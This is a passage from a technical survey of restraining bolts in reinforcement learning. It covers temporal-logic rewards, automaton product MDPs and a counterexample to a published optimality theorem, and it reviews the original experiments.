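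Another remedy is to write rules about the past, such as "a request has been made, and now there is coffee". *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that computing the DFA takes exponentially less computation when the rule is written in a past-tense version of either logic. These versions can express exactly the same rules as the originals. But converting an existing LTLf formula takes a lot of computation, so the authority has to write its rule in the past tense from the start.

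### Rewards that depend on history

The drink-and-snack rule doesn't fit the Markov assumption, because handing over a cola deserves a reward if the guest has had only a snack and none if the guest has already had a drink. A reward of this kind is *non-Markovian*. Formally it is a function of the entire sequence of states and actions so far:

R̄ : (S × A)* → ℝ

No one could list the reward function's values, since there are infinitely many possible histories. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed describing the function with temporal logic instead. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee, but only if somebody asked for it. The authority supplies a list of formulas φ₁, …, φₘ with rewards r₁, …, rₘ, and after each step the agent receives rᵢ for every φᵢ that the trace so far satisfies.

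Each formula is checked against the history so far. The ban on serving alcohol to minors is therefore satisfied from the first step, and the robot collects its reward at every step until it breaks the rule. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, never breaking the rule earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and serving a minor one beer forfeits whatever remains of that sum. The drink-and-snack reward starts only when the guest has had both items, and would then continue at every step. To give a reward only at the end of the evening, De Giacomo and colleagues let the formulas include a special fluent, *Done*, that becomes true when the episode is over.

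A reward that arrives only at the end makes learning slow, because the robot has to complete the whole task by chance before it receives any reward. De Giacomo and colleagues' implementation therefore gives part of the reward early, as the automaton advances. Adalat and Belardinelli's *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) addresses the same problem by replacing true and false in the logic with degrees of satisfaction, so that rewards arrive more continuously during training.

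### Why the robot needs q even if it can see everything

In the small party above, only q differed between the robot's two visits to the bar. The fluents were the same both times, so observing them would not have helped. For the drink-and-snack rule, we can calculate how badly a robot with one guest to serve does if it chooses its actions from the current state alone.

If the robot's policy at the bar is "fetch a drink", it serves one drink, then fetches another and breaks the rule. "Fetch a snack" fails in the same way. If it chooses at random, fetching a drink with probability p, it serves one of each in its first two deliveries with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. With two guests there are four different errands, and the best random policy completes all four without repeating one with probability 4!/4⁴, about 9%. A robot that also receives q can succeed every time by fetching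 a snack when q is "drink only" and a drink when q is "snack only".

A robot that remembered its entire history could do equally well, but it would have to learn a separate response to each of an ever-growing number of histories.

### Turning the history into part of the state

The remedy is to store the relevant history in the state, so that the reward can be computed without looking back at earlier steps. The coffee robot needs only one extra bit, which records whether somebody has asked. Bacchus and colleagues observed that finding a good extension by hand generally "requires considerable cleverness", and wrote an algorithm to do it. They express rewards in past-tense logic and attach to each state a label, itself a formula, that records the relevant facts about earlier steps. The algorithm finds these labels by working out what must have been true one step earlier for a reward formula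 to be true now.

Some short rules require an agent to track a lot of history. Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever a guest was receiving a drink exactly twenty steps earlier. It has to know whether a guest was receiving a drink at each of the last twenty steps, which makes 2²⁰ labels, or about a million. Bacchus and colleagues use this kind of case to show that the growth can be unavoidable, because an agent needs that many distinctions to behave optimally, whatever method produces them.

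Brafman and colleagues replaced the labels with the states of automata. Let automaton i track formula φᵢ, with transition function δᵢ and accepting states Fᵢ. A state of the *extended MDP* lists the current state of every automaton together with the original state:

(q₁, …, qₘ, s)

The actions stay the same. In the version that De Giacomo and colleagues use, the probability of moving from (q₁, …, qₘ, s) to (q′₁, …, q′ₘ, s′) under action a is

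- Tr(s, a, s′), the original probability, if q′ᵢ = δᵢ(qᵢ, s′) for every i
- 0 otherwise

and the reward for the move is the sum of rᵢ over all i for which q′ᵢ is in Fᵢ. This is called a *product construction*, because its states are combinations of automaton states and original states.

Suppose the robot is at the guest's table with crisps in its gripper, and a handover succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing. If q is "drink only", handing over the crisps leads to "both" and earns the reward r with probability 0.9, and leaves q at "drink only" and earns nothing with probability 0.1. If q is "snack only", the same action leads to "failed" with probability 0.9. The original state s is identical in the two cases, but the extended state determines both the probabilities and the reward, as the Markov assumption requires.

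### The equivalence theorem

Brafman and colleagues prove that the extended MDP is equivalent to the original process with its history-dependent reward. They use Bacchus and colleagues' three-part definition of equivalence.

1. Every original state s has a starting version in the extended MDP, which represents s with no history behind it. Here it is s together with the starting state of each automaton.
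2. Whenever an action can lead from s to s′, the same action leads from any extended version of s to exactly one extended version of s′, with the same probability.
3. A trace that begins in an original state and the matching trace that begins in its starting version earn the same rewards.

The proof relies on the automata being deterministic. A sequence of original states determines the sequence of automaton states, so adding the automaton states leaves every probability unchanged. Because automaton i is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies φᵢ, both processes give the same reward at every step.

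Policies therefore translate in both directions. A policy for the extended MDP chooses an action based on (q₁, …, qₘ, s). To use it in the original process, we run the automata alongside and choose the same action, so the translated policy depends on history only through the automaton states. The extended process is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that needs no further memory. The theorem guarantees that the translation of this policy is optimal for the original problem, even compared with policies that use the entire history.

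A learning agent does not need to carry out the construction explicitly. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the agent can apply Q-learning or Sarsa to the combinations of automaton states and its own state s without knowing the transition probabilities or the formulas.

Adding a rule later requires only adding its automaton to the list. Brafman and colleagues also prove that if each automaton is as small as possible and each rule keeps its own reward, the combined rules cannot be tracked with a smaller set of automaton states. This result concerns the logic of the rules, so some of those states may never occur in practice. If the only guest is allergic to everything on the snack table and refuses all snacks, the automaton still contains the states "snack only" and "both", even though they are never reached.

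The automata so far take the agent's own state s as input, which means the agent must observe every fluent in a rule. A restraining bolt instead computes the automaton states from fluents hidden from the agent, and this case needs a separate theorem.

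## Reducing the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning

A restrained robot chooses its actions from q and its own state s, and never observes the fluents that determine q. De Giacomo and colleagues claim in their Theorem 6 that ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (q, s) can still find a policy as good as any that uses the robot's whole history of observations. One step of their proof does not follow from their stated assumptions, and a party with a single guest is a counterexample to it. The theorem holds under an extra condition, which most of their experiments seem to meet.

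### The formal problem

An instance of the problem consists of an agent and a bolt. The agent is an MDP ⟨S, A, Tr, R⟩ and has to discover the transition probabilities Tr and rewards R by acting. The bolt consists of the set ℒ of all fluent configurations and a list of rules with their rewards, (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ).

The bolt tracks rule φᵢ with an automaton that has states Qᵢ and accepting states Fᵢ. Let q stand for the current states of all m automata together. The total reward for a step from (q, s) to (q′, s′) under action a is then

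R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ

where the sum includes every i for which q′ᵢ is in Fᵢ. A solution is a policy of the form

ρ : (Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S)* → A

that maximises the expected discounted sum of R″. A solution may therefore use something the robot saw ten minutes ago. The definition asks for as much reward as possible and doesn't demand that any rule be satisfied.

Take a robot that serves wine and juice. Handing over a glass of wine earns it 1 from its original reward function, and juice earns 0.5. The host's bolt pays 10 at the end of the evening if no minor has received wine. As a formula, the rule is

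◇Done ∧ □(minor → ¬wine)

Its automaton has three states. It stays in "open" while the party continues and no minor has received wine, moves to "satisfied" if the party ends that way, and moves to "failed" if a minor receives wine. Only "satisfied" is accepting. Without the fluent *Done*, the bolt would give a reward at every compliant step, which can lead an agent to delay, as a later section shows. The examples below use γ = 1, so later rewards count in full.

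### How the proof of Theorem 6 works

De Giacomo and colleagues pass through three decision processes, each with a different state.

| Stage | State of the process | What the policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 4 | (s, ℓ), with rewards that depend on history | every pair (q, s) so far |
| Lemma 5 | (q, s, ℓ) | the latest pair (q, s) |
| Theorem 6 | (q, s) | the latest pair (q, s) |

Lemma 4 relies on the assumption that s, ℓ and a together determine the probability of each next pair (s′, ℓ′). De Giacomo and colleagues also assume that summing these probabilities over ℓ′ gives the agent's own Tr, so the probability of s′ alone depends only on s and a. The pairs (s, ℓ) then form a process with history-dependent rewards, the kind that the previous section converted into an MDP.

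The reduction requires the agent's own reward to take the same form as the bolt's. It therefore uses one formula for each combination (s, a, s′), which is true when the latest step was that combination and gives a reward of R(s, a, s′). The number of these formulas is exponential in the number of features of s, but they drop out at the next stage because remembering the latest step doesn't require an automaton. Since the agent can't observe ℓ, the lemma admits only policies that use ℓ through q.

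For Lemma 5, they use the product construction to add q to the state, which makes the rewards Markovian. They conclude that, "without loss of generality", the policy needs only the latest pair (q, s).

Theorem 6 removes ℓ from the state altogether. The proof uses the *Bellman equation*, which says that the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over everything that could happen. For a policy that takes action a at (q, s), this is

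v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) · [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ · v(q′, s′, ℓ′)]

with the sum taken over all q′, s′ and ℓ′. The argument then goes as follows.

1. The reward R″ contains neither ℓ nor ℓ′.
2. The bolt can compute q′ from q and ℓ′ without using ℓ. De Giacomo and colleagues infer that P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).
3. After this substitution, the current ℓ no longer appears on the right-hand side. So the value doesn't depend on ℓ, and they write it as v(q, s).
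4. Adding up the probabilities over ℓ′ leaves

v(q, s) = Σ P(q′, s′ | q, s, a) · [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ · v(q′, s′)]

This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (q, s), so the robot can use Q-learning or Sarsa on those pairs. In their 2020 summary, De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds only policies that depend on the latest (q, s), but they say it can still find an optimal solution and cite the 2019 proof.

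### The step that needs another assumption

Step 2 is wrong in general. The literature on bolts doesn't seem to discuss this, so the following is a new check of the proof, not a published correction.

It is true that q and ℓ′ determine q′. But the equation in step 2 concerns the joint probability of q′, s′ and ℓ′, and ℓ′ usually depends on ℓ. Under the assumption behind Lemma 4,

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a) if q′ = δ(q, ℓ′), and 0 otherwise

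The current ℓ still appears on the right. A guest who is a minor now will also be a minor at the next step, and neither q nor s needs to contain that fact.

The proof works if q, s and a determine the probabilities of the next pair (q′, s′) regardless of the configuration ℓ. With one step left in the evening, the expected reward depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for every ℓ. With two steps left, it depends on those probabilities and the one-step values, neither of which depends on ℓ. The same argument applies to any number of steps.

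A weaker condition is enough for the theorem itself:

P(q′, s′ | all pairs (q, s) and actions so far, a) = P(q′, s′ | q, s, a)

Once the robot knows the latest q and s, its earlier observations don't improve its predictions. Hidden facts may still affect its reward, provided that its earlier observations reveal nothing more about them. De Giacomo and colleagues call it "necessary" that the value be the same for every ℓ, but this condition is stronger than they need, because no solution can use ℓ directly.

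The trouble begins at Lemma 5. An MDP has an optimal policy without memory, but that policy may need the entire state, which at this stage is (q, s, ℓ), and the robot sees only part of it. This makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), where an agent can often do better by remembering what it saw earlier. Lemma 5 rules out memory before the paper has shown that memory is useless, and the missing justification would have to come from the faulty step in Theorem 6.

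Adding more fluents doesn't help. Fluents that record how long the impatient guest has waited satisfy Lemma 4, but the robot can't observe them, so a robot that counts its own steps may still outperform one that uses only the latest (q, s). Meeting the missing condition requires adding the information to s or q.

### A minor in a fixed seat

Suppose an adult always sits at table 1 and a fifteen-year-old always sits at table 2. The robot serves table 1 first, and the party ends when it has served table 2. The evening can go in four ways.

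| Table 1 | Table 2 | From deliveries | From the bolt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | juice | 1.5 | 10 | 11.5 |
| juice | juice | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| wine | wine | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| juice | wine | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Without the bolt, the robot would serve wine at both tables. With it, juice at table 2 is worth 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 and wine is worth 1. At table 1, wine is worth 1 + 10.5 = 11.5 and juice is worth 0.5 + 10.5 = 11. Once the robot's value estimates converge to these numbers, it serves wine to the adult at table 1 and juice to the minor at table 2, although it has no concept of age.

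The missing condition holds at this party. If q is "open", handing over wine at table 2 always leads to "failed", and handing over juice always leads to "satisfied". A robot with a perfect memory could not do better than 11.5.

### A guest whose height the robot sees once

Now suppose the robot receives one guest per evening, and half of the guests are minors. It waits at an empty doorway until the guest arrives, leads the guest to a table, and hands over wine or juice from the two bottles there, which ends the evening. At the door, the robot's camera shows whether the guest is short or tall, and in this example every minor is short and every adult is tall. At the table, the camera points at the bottles, so s no longer includes the guest's height.

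This party meets all of De Giacomo and colleagues' stated assumptions. Height belongs to s and age belongs to ℓ, so the two descriptions share no features. Together, s, ℓ and a determine the probabilities of what comes next, and the probabilities for the next agent state alone depend only on s and a. But at the table, with q at "open", handing over wine leads to "failed" with probability 1 if the guest is a minor and 0 if the guest is an adult. Step 2 of the proof would require the same probability for both.

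| Policy | If the guest is an adult | If the guest is a minor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always wine | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| always juice | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| wine if the guest was tall at the door, otherwise juice | 11 | 10.5 | 10.75 |

The third policy is the best, and it counts as a solution because the formal definition allows a policy to use the whole history of (q, s). A robot that acts only on the latest pair can't follow it, since "open, at the table" is the same pair for both kinds of guest. The best it can do is serve juice to everyone. Choosing at random doesn't help, since serving wine with probability p earns 10.5 − 4.5p on average. So the theorem, as De Giacomo and colleagues state it, is false for this party.

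Without memory, the robot loses only a quarter of a point here, and the only harm is that adults have to drink juice. With different numbers, it would break the host's rule. Suppose wine earns the robot 8. Always serving wine now averages (18 + 8) / 2 = 13, which beats 10.5 for juice, so a robot without memory gives wine to every minor. A robot that remembers the guest's height averages (18 + 10.5) / 2 = 14.25 and never breaks the rule. Any bonus above 15 would make the robot without memory serve juice again, but a later section discusses how to choose the size of the reward.

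The example also shows that the final MDP in the proof isn't always well defined. Its transition probabilities are supposed to be facts about the world that the robot can discover by sampling, but here they depend on what the robot did earlier. If the robot leads every guest to the table, serving wine there breaks the rule half the time. If it learned to turn short guests away at the door, serving wine at the table would never break the rule, even though q, s and the action are the same. Q-learning is therefore trying to estimate a number that can change with the robot's own policy, and the standard proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values assumes that this number is fixed.

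The gap depends on small details of the party. If the bottles stood by the door, the robot could pick one up while the guest was still in view. The bottle in its gripper is part of s, so at the table s would still indicate whether the guest was short, and the robot would earn the full 10.75 without any change to its software.

### Why the automaton forgets what the robot needs

Although q is meant to supply memory, it does not help at the door. Whether the guest there is short or tall, the requirement for the rest of the evening is the same, that minors get no wine. The bolt's minimal automaton therefore merges the two cases, even though they differ in what will happen if the robot pours wine. The automaton keeps enough information about the past to evaluate what the robot does, but the robot may need more than that to predict the evaluation.

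*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the same difference. The agent moves between three rooms and a hallway and sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green room or the blue one, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. A reward machine with a single state can assign this reward correctly, since it only has to detect that the agent has eaten a cookie. But such a machine gives the agent no memory, so an agent that has just found the blue room empty and returned to the hallway can't tell that it should try the green room next.

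They call a reward machine *perfect* if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. Theorem 6 needs this condition, with (q, s) as the observation, but omits it. They prove that with a perfect machine, an optimal policy based on the current observation and machine state is also optimal for the whole partially observable problem. A perfect machine for the cookie task has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room.

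The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A three-state machine also supports an optimal policy in the cookie task, because the agent can always check the blue room first and only has to remember whether the cookie is in the green one. Likewise, if wine and juice earned the waiter the same reward, it could act optimally without remembering heights by serving juice to everyone.

### What published work says about the condition

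De Giacomo later helped to develop a general version of the same idea. Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, define a *Markov abstraction* as a function α that maps each history h to one of finitely many states. Two histories may share a state only if the same things follow from them with the same probabilities:

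if α(h₁) = α(h₂), then D(· | h₁, a) = D(· | h₂, a) for every action a

Here D gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Theorem 6 requires the function that maps each history to its latest pair (q, s) to be a Markov abstraction. This condition fails at the one-guest party, where a history that began with a short guest and one that began with a tall guest end in the same pair but lead to different results.

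In their introduction, Ronca and colleagues list the 2019 bolt paper among works whose setting is simpler than theirs because "transitions are still assumed to be Markov". The 2019 paper assumes Markov transitions for the pairs (s, ℓ) and, separately, for s alone. Theorem 6 needs them for the pairs (q, s), which doesn't follow from either assumption. Ronca and colleagues don't discuss the theorem's proof, so it is unclear whether they noticed the difference.

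Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study a setting similar to the restraining bolt's, in which the agent has a reward machine but can't reliably detect the events that drive it. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state combines the states of the environment and the machine. They also find that showing the agent the true labels, which correspond to the bolt's fluents, can change its best behaviour only if it observes just part of the environment's state. An agent that observes the full state could work out the labels from its own history.

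Li and colleagues' counterexample is smaller than the one-guest party. The world is in one of two states with equal probability and never changes, the agent always observes the same thing, and each action earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Without labels the agent can only guess and earns 0.5 per step on average, whereas labels let it identify the state and choose correctly from then on. A restrained agent falls between the two because it receives q, a summary of the labels. Li and colleagues don't consider an agent that receives the exact machine state while the labels stay hidden, so their result doesn't directly settle the bolt's case.

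In a *regular decision process*, the world's own behaviour can also depend on history. A hidden finite automaton reads the agent's actions and observations, and its state determines the probabilities of the next observation. The one-guest party is an example, with an automaton whose state records "short" or "tall". In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) contrast these processes with reward machines, which put the dependence on history in the reward and leave the rest of the world Markovian. The bolt's theory makes a similar division, but the one-guest party does not fit it because the robot's view of the world at the table depends on what happened at the door.

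### Giving the robot the missing memory

The robot's maker can fix the one-guest party example by adding a bit to s that records whether the last guest at the door was short. The robot then earns 10.75 on average while acting only on the latest (q, s). But someone has to realise that height matters and how it relates to the host's rule, and this is part of the knowledge linking the two descriptions of the world that the bolt was supposed to make unnecessary.

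The host could instead add a second rule to the bolt, ◇minor, with a reward of 0. The rule never changes the robot's total reward, but its automaton moves to a new state as soon as the bolt detects a minor, and the robot receives that state as part of q. The robot then no longer needs to have seen the guest's height. The drawback is that q now directly reveals the guest's age group.

A learner can also discover what to remember. Li and colleagues note that any method for POMDPs could in principle apply, such as a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Ronca and colleagues instead have the agent learn an automaton from its own histories while it learns to act. They prove that a Markov abstraction exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many *belief states*. A belief state is the set of probabilities the agent should assign to the hidden facts,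 given what it has observed. The robot waiter has three belief states, in which the guest is certainly a minor, is certainly an adult, or has not arrived yet. A small automaton would therefore be enough, and nobody would have to tell the robot how height relates to the bolt.

There is some evidence that learned automata do this well. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested learned reward machines on three partially observable tasks and found that they clearly outperformed several standard methods with recurrent networks. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, agents that learned reward machines from unreliable labels did about as well as agents with handcrafted ones, and better than agents that stored their history in recurrent networks. Both methods must be given a vocabulary of detectable events, though. For a restrained robot, these would have to be events in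 its own description of the world, such as "the guest is short", because the robot has no access to the bolt's fluents.

Checking whether a robot needs more memory can be harder than giving it some. Suppose the waiter has settled on serving everyone juice, and its maker searches a year of records for a connection between guests' height and the bolt's signals. The maker will find none, because juice never breaks the rule. The records fit both a world where wine is forbidden only for short guests and one where wine breaks the rule at random half the time.

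Murjani and Patel prove that if two models assign the same probability to every history a policy can produce, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them. Even a policy that visits every state of the hidden automaton can fail to distinguish them. In their example, an agent in a maze sees a cue and can then wait or run to the end, where the cue matters. If the agent always waits, nobody can tell from its records whether the cue meant anything.

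They also give an algorithm that takes two candidate models and a policy, determines whether data from the policy can distinguish the models, and if so finds the shortest test that does. It agreed with an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. When the policy can't distinguish the models, running the algorithm again with more actions allowed finds the missing experiment. In the waiter's case, the experiment is to serve wine to a guest who was short at the door, which a maker would presumably prefer to try in simulation. The maker has to write down both models first, so the method can only test a suspicion about height that the maker already has.

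### Whether the original experiments meet the condition

In most of De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments, the robot's observations and actions seem to contain everything relevant. In the grid game Sapientino, the bolt observes the colour of the current cell and whether the robot has just beeped. The robot's position and the layout of the grid determine the colour, and the beep is one of the robot's actions. The condition also holds at the simulated cocktail party, provided that the guests keep their ages from one episode to the next, because they sit in fixed, known positions and the automaton records who has received what.

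In both cases the hidden fluents are a function of what the robot observes or does, so a reward machine would have worked too. The condition can also hold where no such function exists. For example, if the guests swap seats at random before every delivery, even a perfect memory wouldn't help the robot predict who will take the next glass.

Breakout probably fails the condition. The agent observes the paddle and the ball's position and direction, while the bolt observes which bricks are left. The ball's next direction depends on whether a brick is still in its way. An automaton for the left-to-right rule only has to track which columns are complete, since the bolt can check the individual bricks at every step. So the remaining bricks can differ between two moments with the same q and s, and an agent that remembered where the ball had bounced could predict its path better. Even the assumption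 that s alone is Markovian looks doubtful for this game.

The Breakout agents nevertheless learned to clear the columns in the required order. This gives Theorem 6 only limited support, because the theorem is about optimal policies. De Giacomo and colleagues set each experiment's time limit so that the agent would always find a policy consistent with the rules, "although in general not optimal", and they didn't compare their agents with any that had a memory.

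## Training with a bolt: the experiments

De Giacomo and colleagues tested their method in four simulated worlds, and every agent whose results they published learned to satisfy its rules. These early results are good evidence that the method can work, but only weak evidence about harder cases, because the worlds were small and the tests gave the method few chances to fail.

### Three programs and two sets of sensors

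De Giacomo and colleagues train with three separate programs: a simulator of the world, the bolt and the learner. After each action, the simulator sends the new state to the other two, which read it through "virtual sensors". Each virtual sensor returns only what its real counterpart would detect, so the party robot gets positions while the bolt gets ages and deliveries. The group kept the core code of the learner and the bolt the same in every world, and rewrote only the virtual sensors and the formulas.

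The plan is to replace the simulator with the real world, and the virtual sensors with real ones, after training. The bolt's extra reward no longer matters then, because the learning is over. But the bolt has to stay attached, since the policy still needs q.

Detaching the bolt would therefore not restore the unrestrained robot. Suppose the input for q stays at its starting value, "nobody served". If the trained robot starts an evening by taking guest 1 a drink, it will keep returning to the bar and taking guest 1 another. To get the old robot back, the owner would need a copy of its table of values from before the training.

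For some rules, the owner could detach the bolt without trouble. In the wine-and-juice example of the previous section, q stays at "open" all evening unless a minor gets wine. A robot that has learned to avoid giving minors wine never acts on any other value of q, so its owner could fix the input at "open". The Rome group's experiments all involve counting or a set order, so their agents depend on q throughout.

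### How an episode ends

The training software resets the world and starts a new episode when any of these happens:

- The automaton reaches a state in which the formula is satisfied.
- The automaton reaches a failure state, from which no formula can be satisfied any more.
- The learner has taken a maximum number of actions.

Ending an episode at the first success suits goals better than prohibitions. The ban on alcohol for minors is satisfied from the first step, so the episode would end before the robot moved, unless the formula used the fluent *Done* to delay success until the end. At the party, the episode ends with the fourth correct delivery, so the robot cannot bring a fifth item, which its original reward would encourage and the rule would forbid. The robot therefore has no training for the part of a real party that continues after everyone has been served.

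Ending an episode at failure adds a hidden penalty. A robot that gives a guest a second drink loses both the bolt's bonus and the rewards for the deliveries it could still have made. De Giacomo and colleagues don't measure how much of the good behaviour comes from the bonus and how much from the reset. A real evening continues after a mistake, with q at "failed". The robot never chose an action from that value in training, so its table has only starting values there, and nothing it has learned discourages it from serving beer to the minor.

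### Shaping and n-step Sarsa

Giving the learner part of the bolt's reward early, as the automaton advances, is a form of *reward shaping*. De Giacomo and colleagues leave out the details for lack of space. Camacho (2018) describes the general technique, which uses the automaton to guide the learner's search when rewards are written in LTLf.

In a standard form of shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, each state has a number called its *potential*, Φ. The learner receives this extra amount for each step:

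γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Suppose the bolt gives a reward of 10 for a completed party and γ is 1. Let the potential be 2.5 for each correct delivery so far, and 0 once the episode is over. The first three deliveries then bring 2.5 each. The fourth brings the reward of 10 minus the 7.5 already received, which is 2.5. A robot that breaks the rule after two deliveries loses the 5 it has received, so its total from the bolt is 0. The total reward for every episode is the same as it would be without shaping, so the best policy doesn't change, but the feedback arrives sooner.

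A cruder scheme might let the robot keep the 5, which would reduce the penalty for breaking the rule. The published papers don't specify which scheme the group used.

The learning algorithm is *n-step Sarsa*. Q-learning's target uses the highest table entry in the new state, whereas Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next. The n-step version also adds up the real rewards of the next n steps before it consults the table. With n = 100 and the rewards numbered from the current step, the target is

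r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹⁹r₁₀₀ + γ¹⁰⁰ · Q(entry reached after 100 steps)

One successful delivery can therefore correct the entries for up to a hundred earlier steps. De Giacomo and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value. With the γ of 0.9 used in earlier examples, it would keep less than 0.01%.

De Giacomo and colleagues set the remaining parameter, ε, to 0.2, which means the agent chooses a random action one time in five. Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including these random moves, so a robot holding a beer learns to stay away from the minor's table, where one wrong move would end the episode. They report that the general trend of their results isn't sensitive to any of these settings.

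The long sequence of real rewards may also have helped with the gap in the theory described in the previous section. When one pair (q, s) covers situations with different prospects, its table entry blends them. A target built mostly from real rewards relies less on such entries.

### The four worlds

The table gives the time limit for each experiment and the behaviour the agents reached. The Minecraft results come from De Giacomo and colleagues' 2020 summary because the 2019 paper mentions that experiment but doesn't show its results.

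| World and agent | Agent observes | Bolt observes | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, moves and fires | paddle; ball's position and direction | which bricks remain | 5 minutes | columns of a 4×6 wall cleared in order |
| Breakout, moves only | same | same | 1 hour | columns of a 4×5 wall cleared in order |
| Sapientino, moves in four directions | position and heading | cell colour; whether the robot has just beeped | 3 minutes | 14 correct visits |
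| Sapientino, turns and drives | same | same | 1 hour | 21 correct visits |
| Cocktail party | positions and heading | identity, age, items received | 3 minutes | 4 correct deliveries |
| Minecraft, moves in four directions | position and heading | resources taken, tools used | 5 minutes | 10 tasks |
| Minecraft, turns and drives | same | same | 15 minutes | 10 tasks |

In Breakout, the agent's original reward is for hitting bricks in any order. The bolt requires it to finish each column before finishing any column further right, though it may knock out some of the bricks in those later columns first. The firing agent can stand under the correct column and shoot, while the other agent has to steer a bouncing ball, which helps to explain why it was given twelve times as long for a smaller wall.

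The hidden bricks also affect the ball, so the Breakout agents probably don't meet the condition of the central theorem. This hardly matters for the firing agent. It can't predict which shot will complete the column and change q, because it can't observe how many bricks are left above it, but its best action is still to keep shooting until q changes. The agent that only moves would benefit more from a memory of the ball's path.

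Sapientino has 21 coloured cells, three of each colour, on a grid of 35 cells. The robot beeps to announce that it is visiting a cell. One rule requires it to visit two cells of each colour, taking the colours in a fixed order, for a total of 14 visits. The other requires it to visit all three cells of each colour, for a total of 21. Without the bolt, the robot learns only to move around the grid, so here the bolt supplies the entire goal instead of restraining the pursuit of an existing one.

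The bolt's listed features don't quite match its formula, which refers to each of the three cells of a colour separately. Colour alone can't distinguish these cells, so the bolt must also have some way to identify the robot's cell.

De Giacomo and colleagues had two robots and two rules for Sapientino, and published results for two of the four combinations. They paired the robot that can move directly in four directions with the 14-visit rule, and the robot that has to turn with the 21-visit rule. The time limits differ by a factor of twenty, but we can't tell from these results how much of that difference is due to the rule and how much to the steering.

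Even the harder combination is a small problem. The robot can be in any of 35 cells and face any of four directions, which makes 140 poses. If it may visit the three cells of a colour in any order, each colour has seven unfinished stages (one with no cells visited, three with one visited, and three with two visited). Seven colours make 49 stages, so the robot has to learn what to do in at most 6,860 situations.

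The party simulator has two guests, two kinds of drink and two kinds of snack, and reproduces a scenario from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. The robot settled on a policy that satisfied the rule after about a minute of simulation. The group thinks better code could shorten this time a lot. The score of 4 means that each guest got one drink and one snack. This is decent evidence that q works as intended, because a robot that chose its errands at random would complete all four without repeats at most about 9% of the time, by the calculation two sections above.

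The score is less informative about the ban on serving alcohol to minors, the rule that made the example interesting. It counts deliveries, and De Giacomo and colleagues don't report whether either simulated guest was a minor. They do write that the policy satisfied the bolt's specification, which includes that ban.

Besides the rules for the ten tasks, the Minecraft-like world has a rule that forbids the "get" and "use" actions unless the robot is near a resource or a tool. No other rule in the Rome group's experiments only prohibits behaviour. The published score counts completed tasks, so it doesn't show how often the robots broke this rule.

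### Comparisons that are missing

De Giacomo and colleagues set the time limits so that every agent would succeed, and would presumably have given a slower agent longer. The agents' success in every experiment therefore can't count as a success rate. The limits still give a rough idea of training time, ranging from three minutes to an hour for unoptimised, single-threaded Python code.

The score curves show the best policy found so far, in test runs without random actions, so they don't show how often the agent's current policy got worse again or how often the agent broke the rules while exploring. An authority that plans to let a robot learn in a real room would want to know both.

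Some simple comparisons would have made the results much stronger. An agent that receives the bolt's reward but not q should fail at most of these tasks, and testing one would have confirmed that the agent needs q. Testing an agent that observes all the fluents would have shown how much separating the two descriptions slows learning. De Giacomo and colleagues discuss the related method of Toro Icarte's group but don't run it on the same tasks.

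The largest gap in these experiments is that the agent's own reward never really conflicts with the rule. The Breakout agent gets its reward for every brick whatever the order, so clearing them from left to right only takes it somewhat longer. The party robot gets a reward for any delivery, and juice seems to earn it as much as beer. A harder test would give the robot several times more reward for beer and then vary the size of the bolt's bonus. In the Vienna group's later experiments, with a merchant and with Pac-Man, obeying the rule can reduce the agent's reward.

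De Giacomo and colleagues expect that, with enough training, a policy learned in simulation will also satisfy the rules in the real world. All their published results come from simulators, where guests stay at their tables and sensors are always accurate.

### Learning a rule from another agent

In 2020 the Rome group used the bolt to pass a task from one agent to another. The usual way to learn from a demonstration is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that would explain what an expert did. This normally requires the expert and the learner to share states and actions. Too many reward functions also fit the expert's behaviour, since a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

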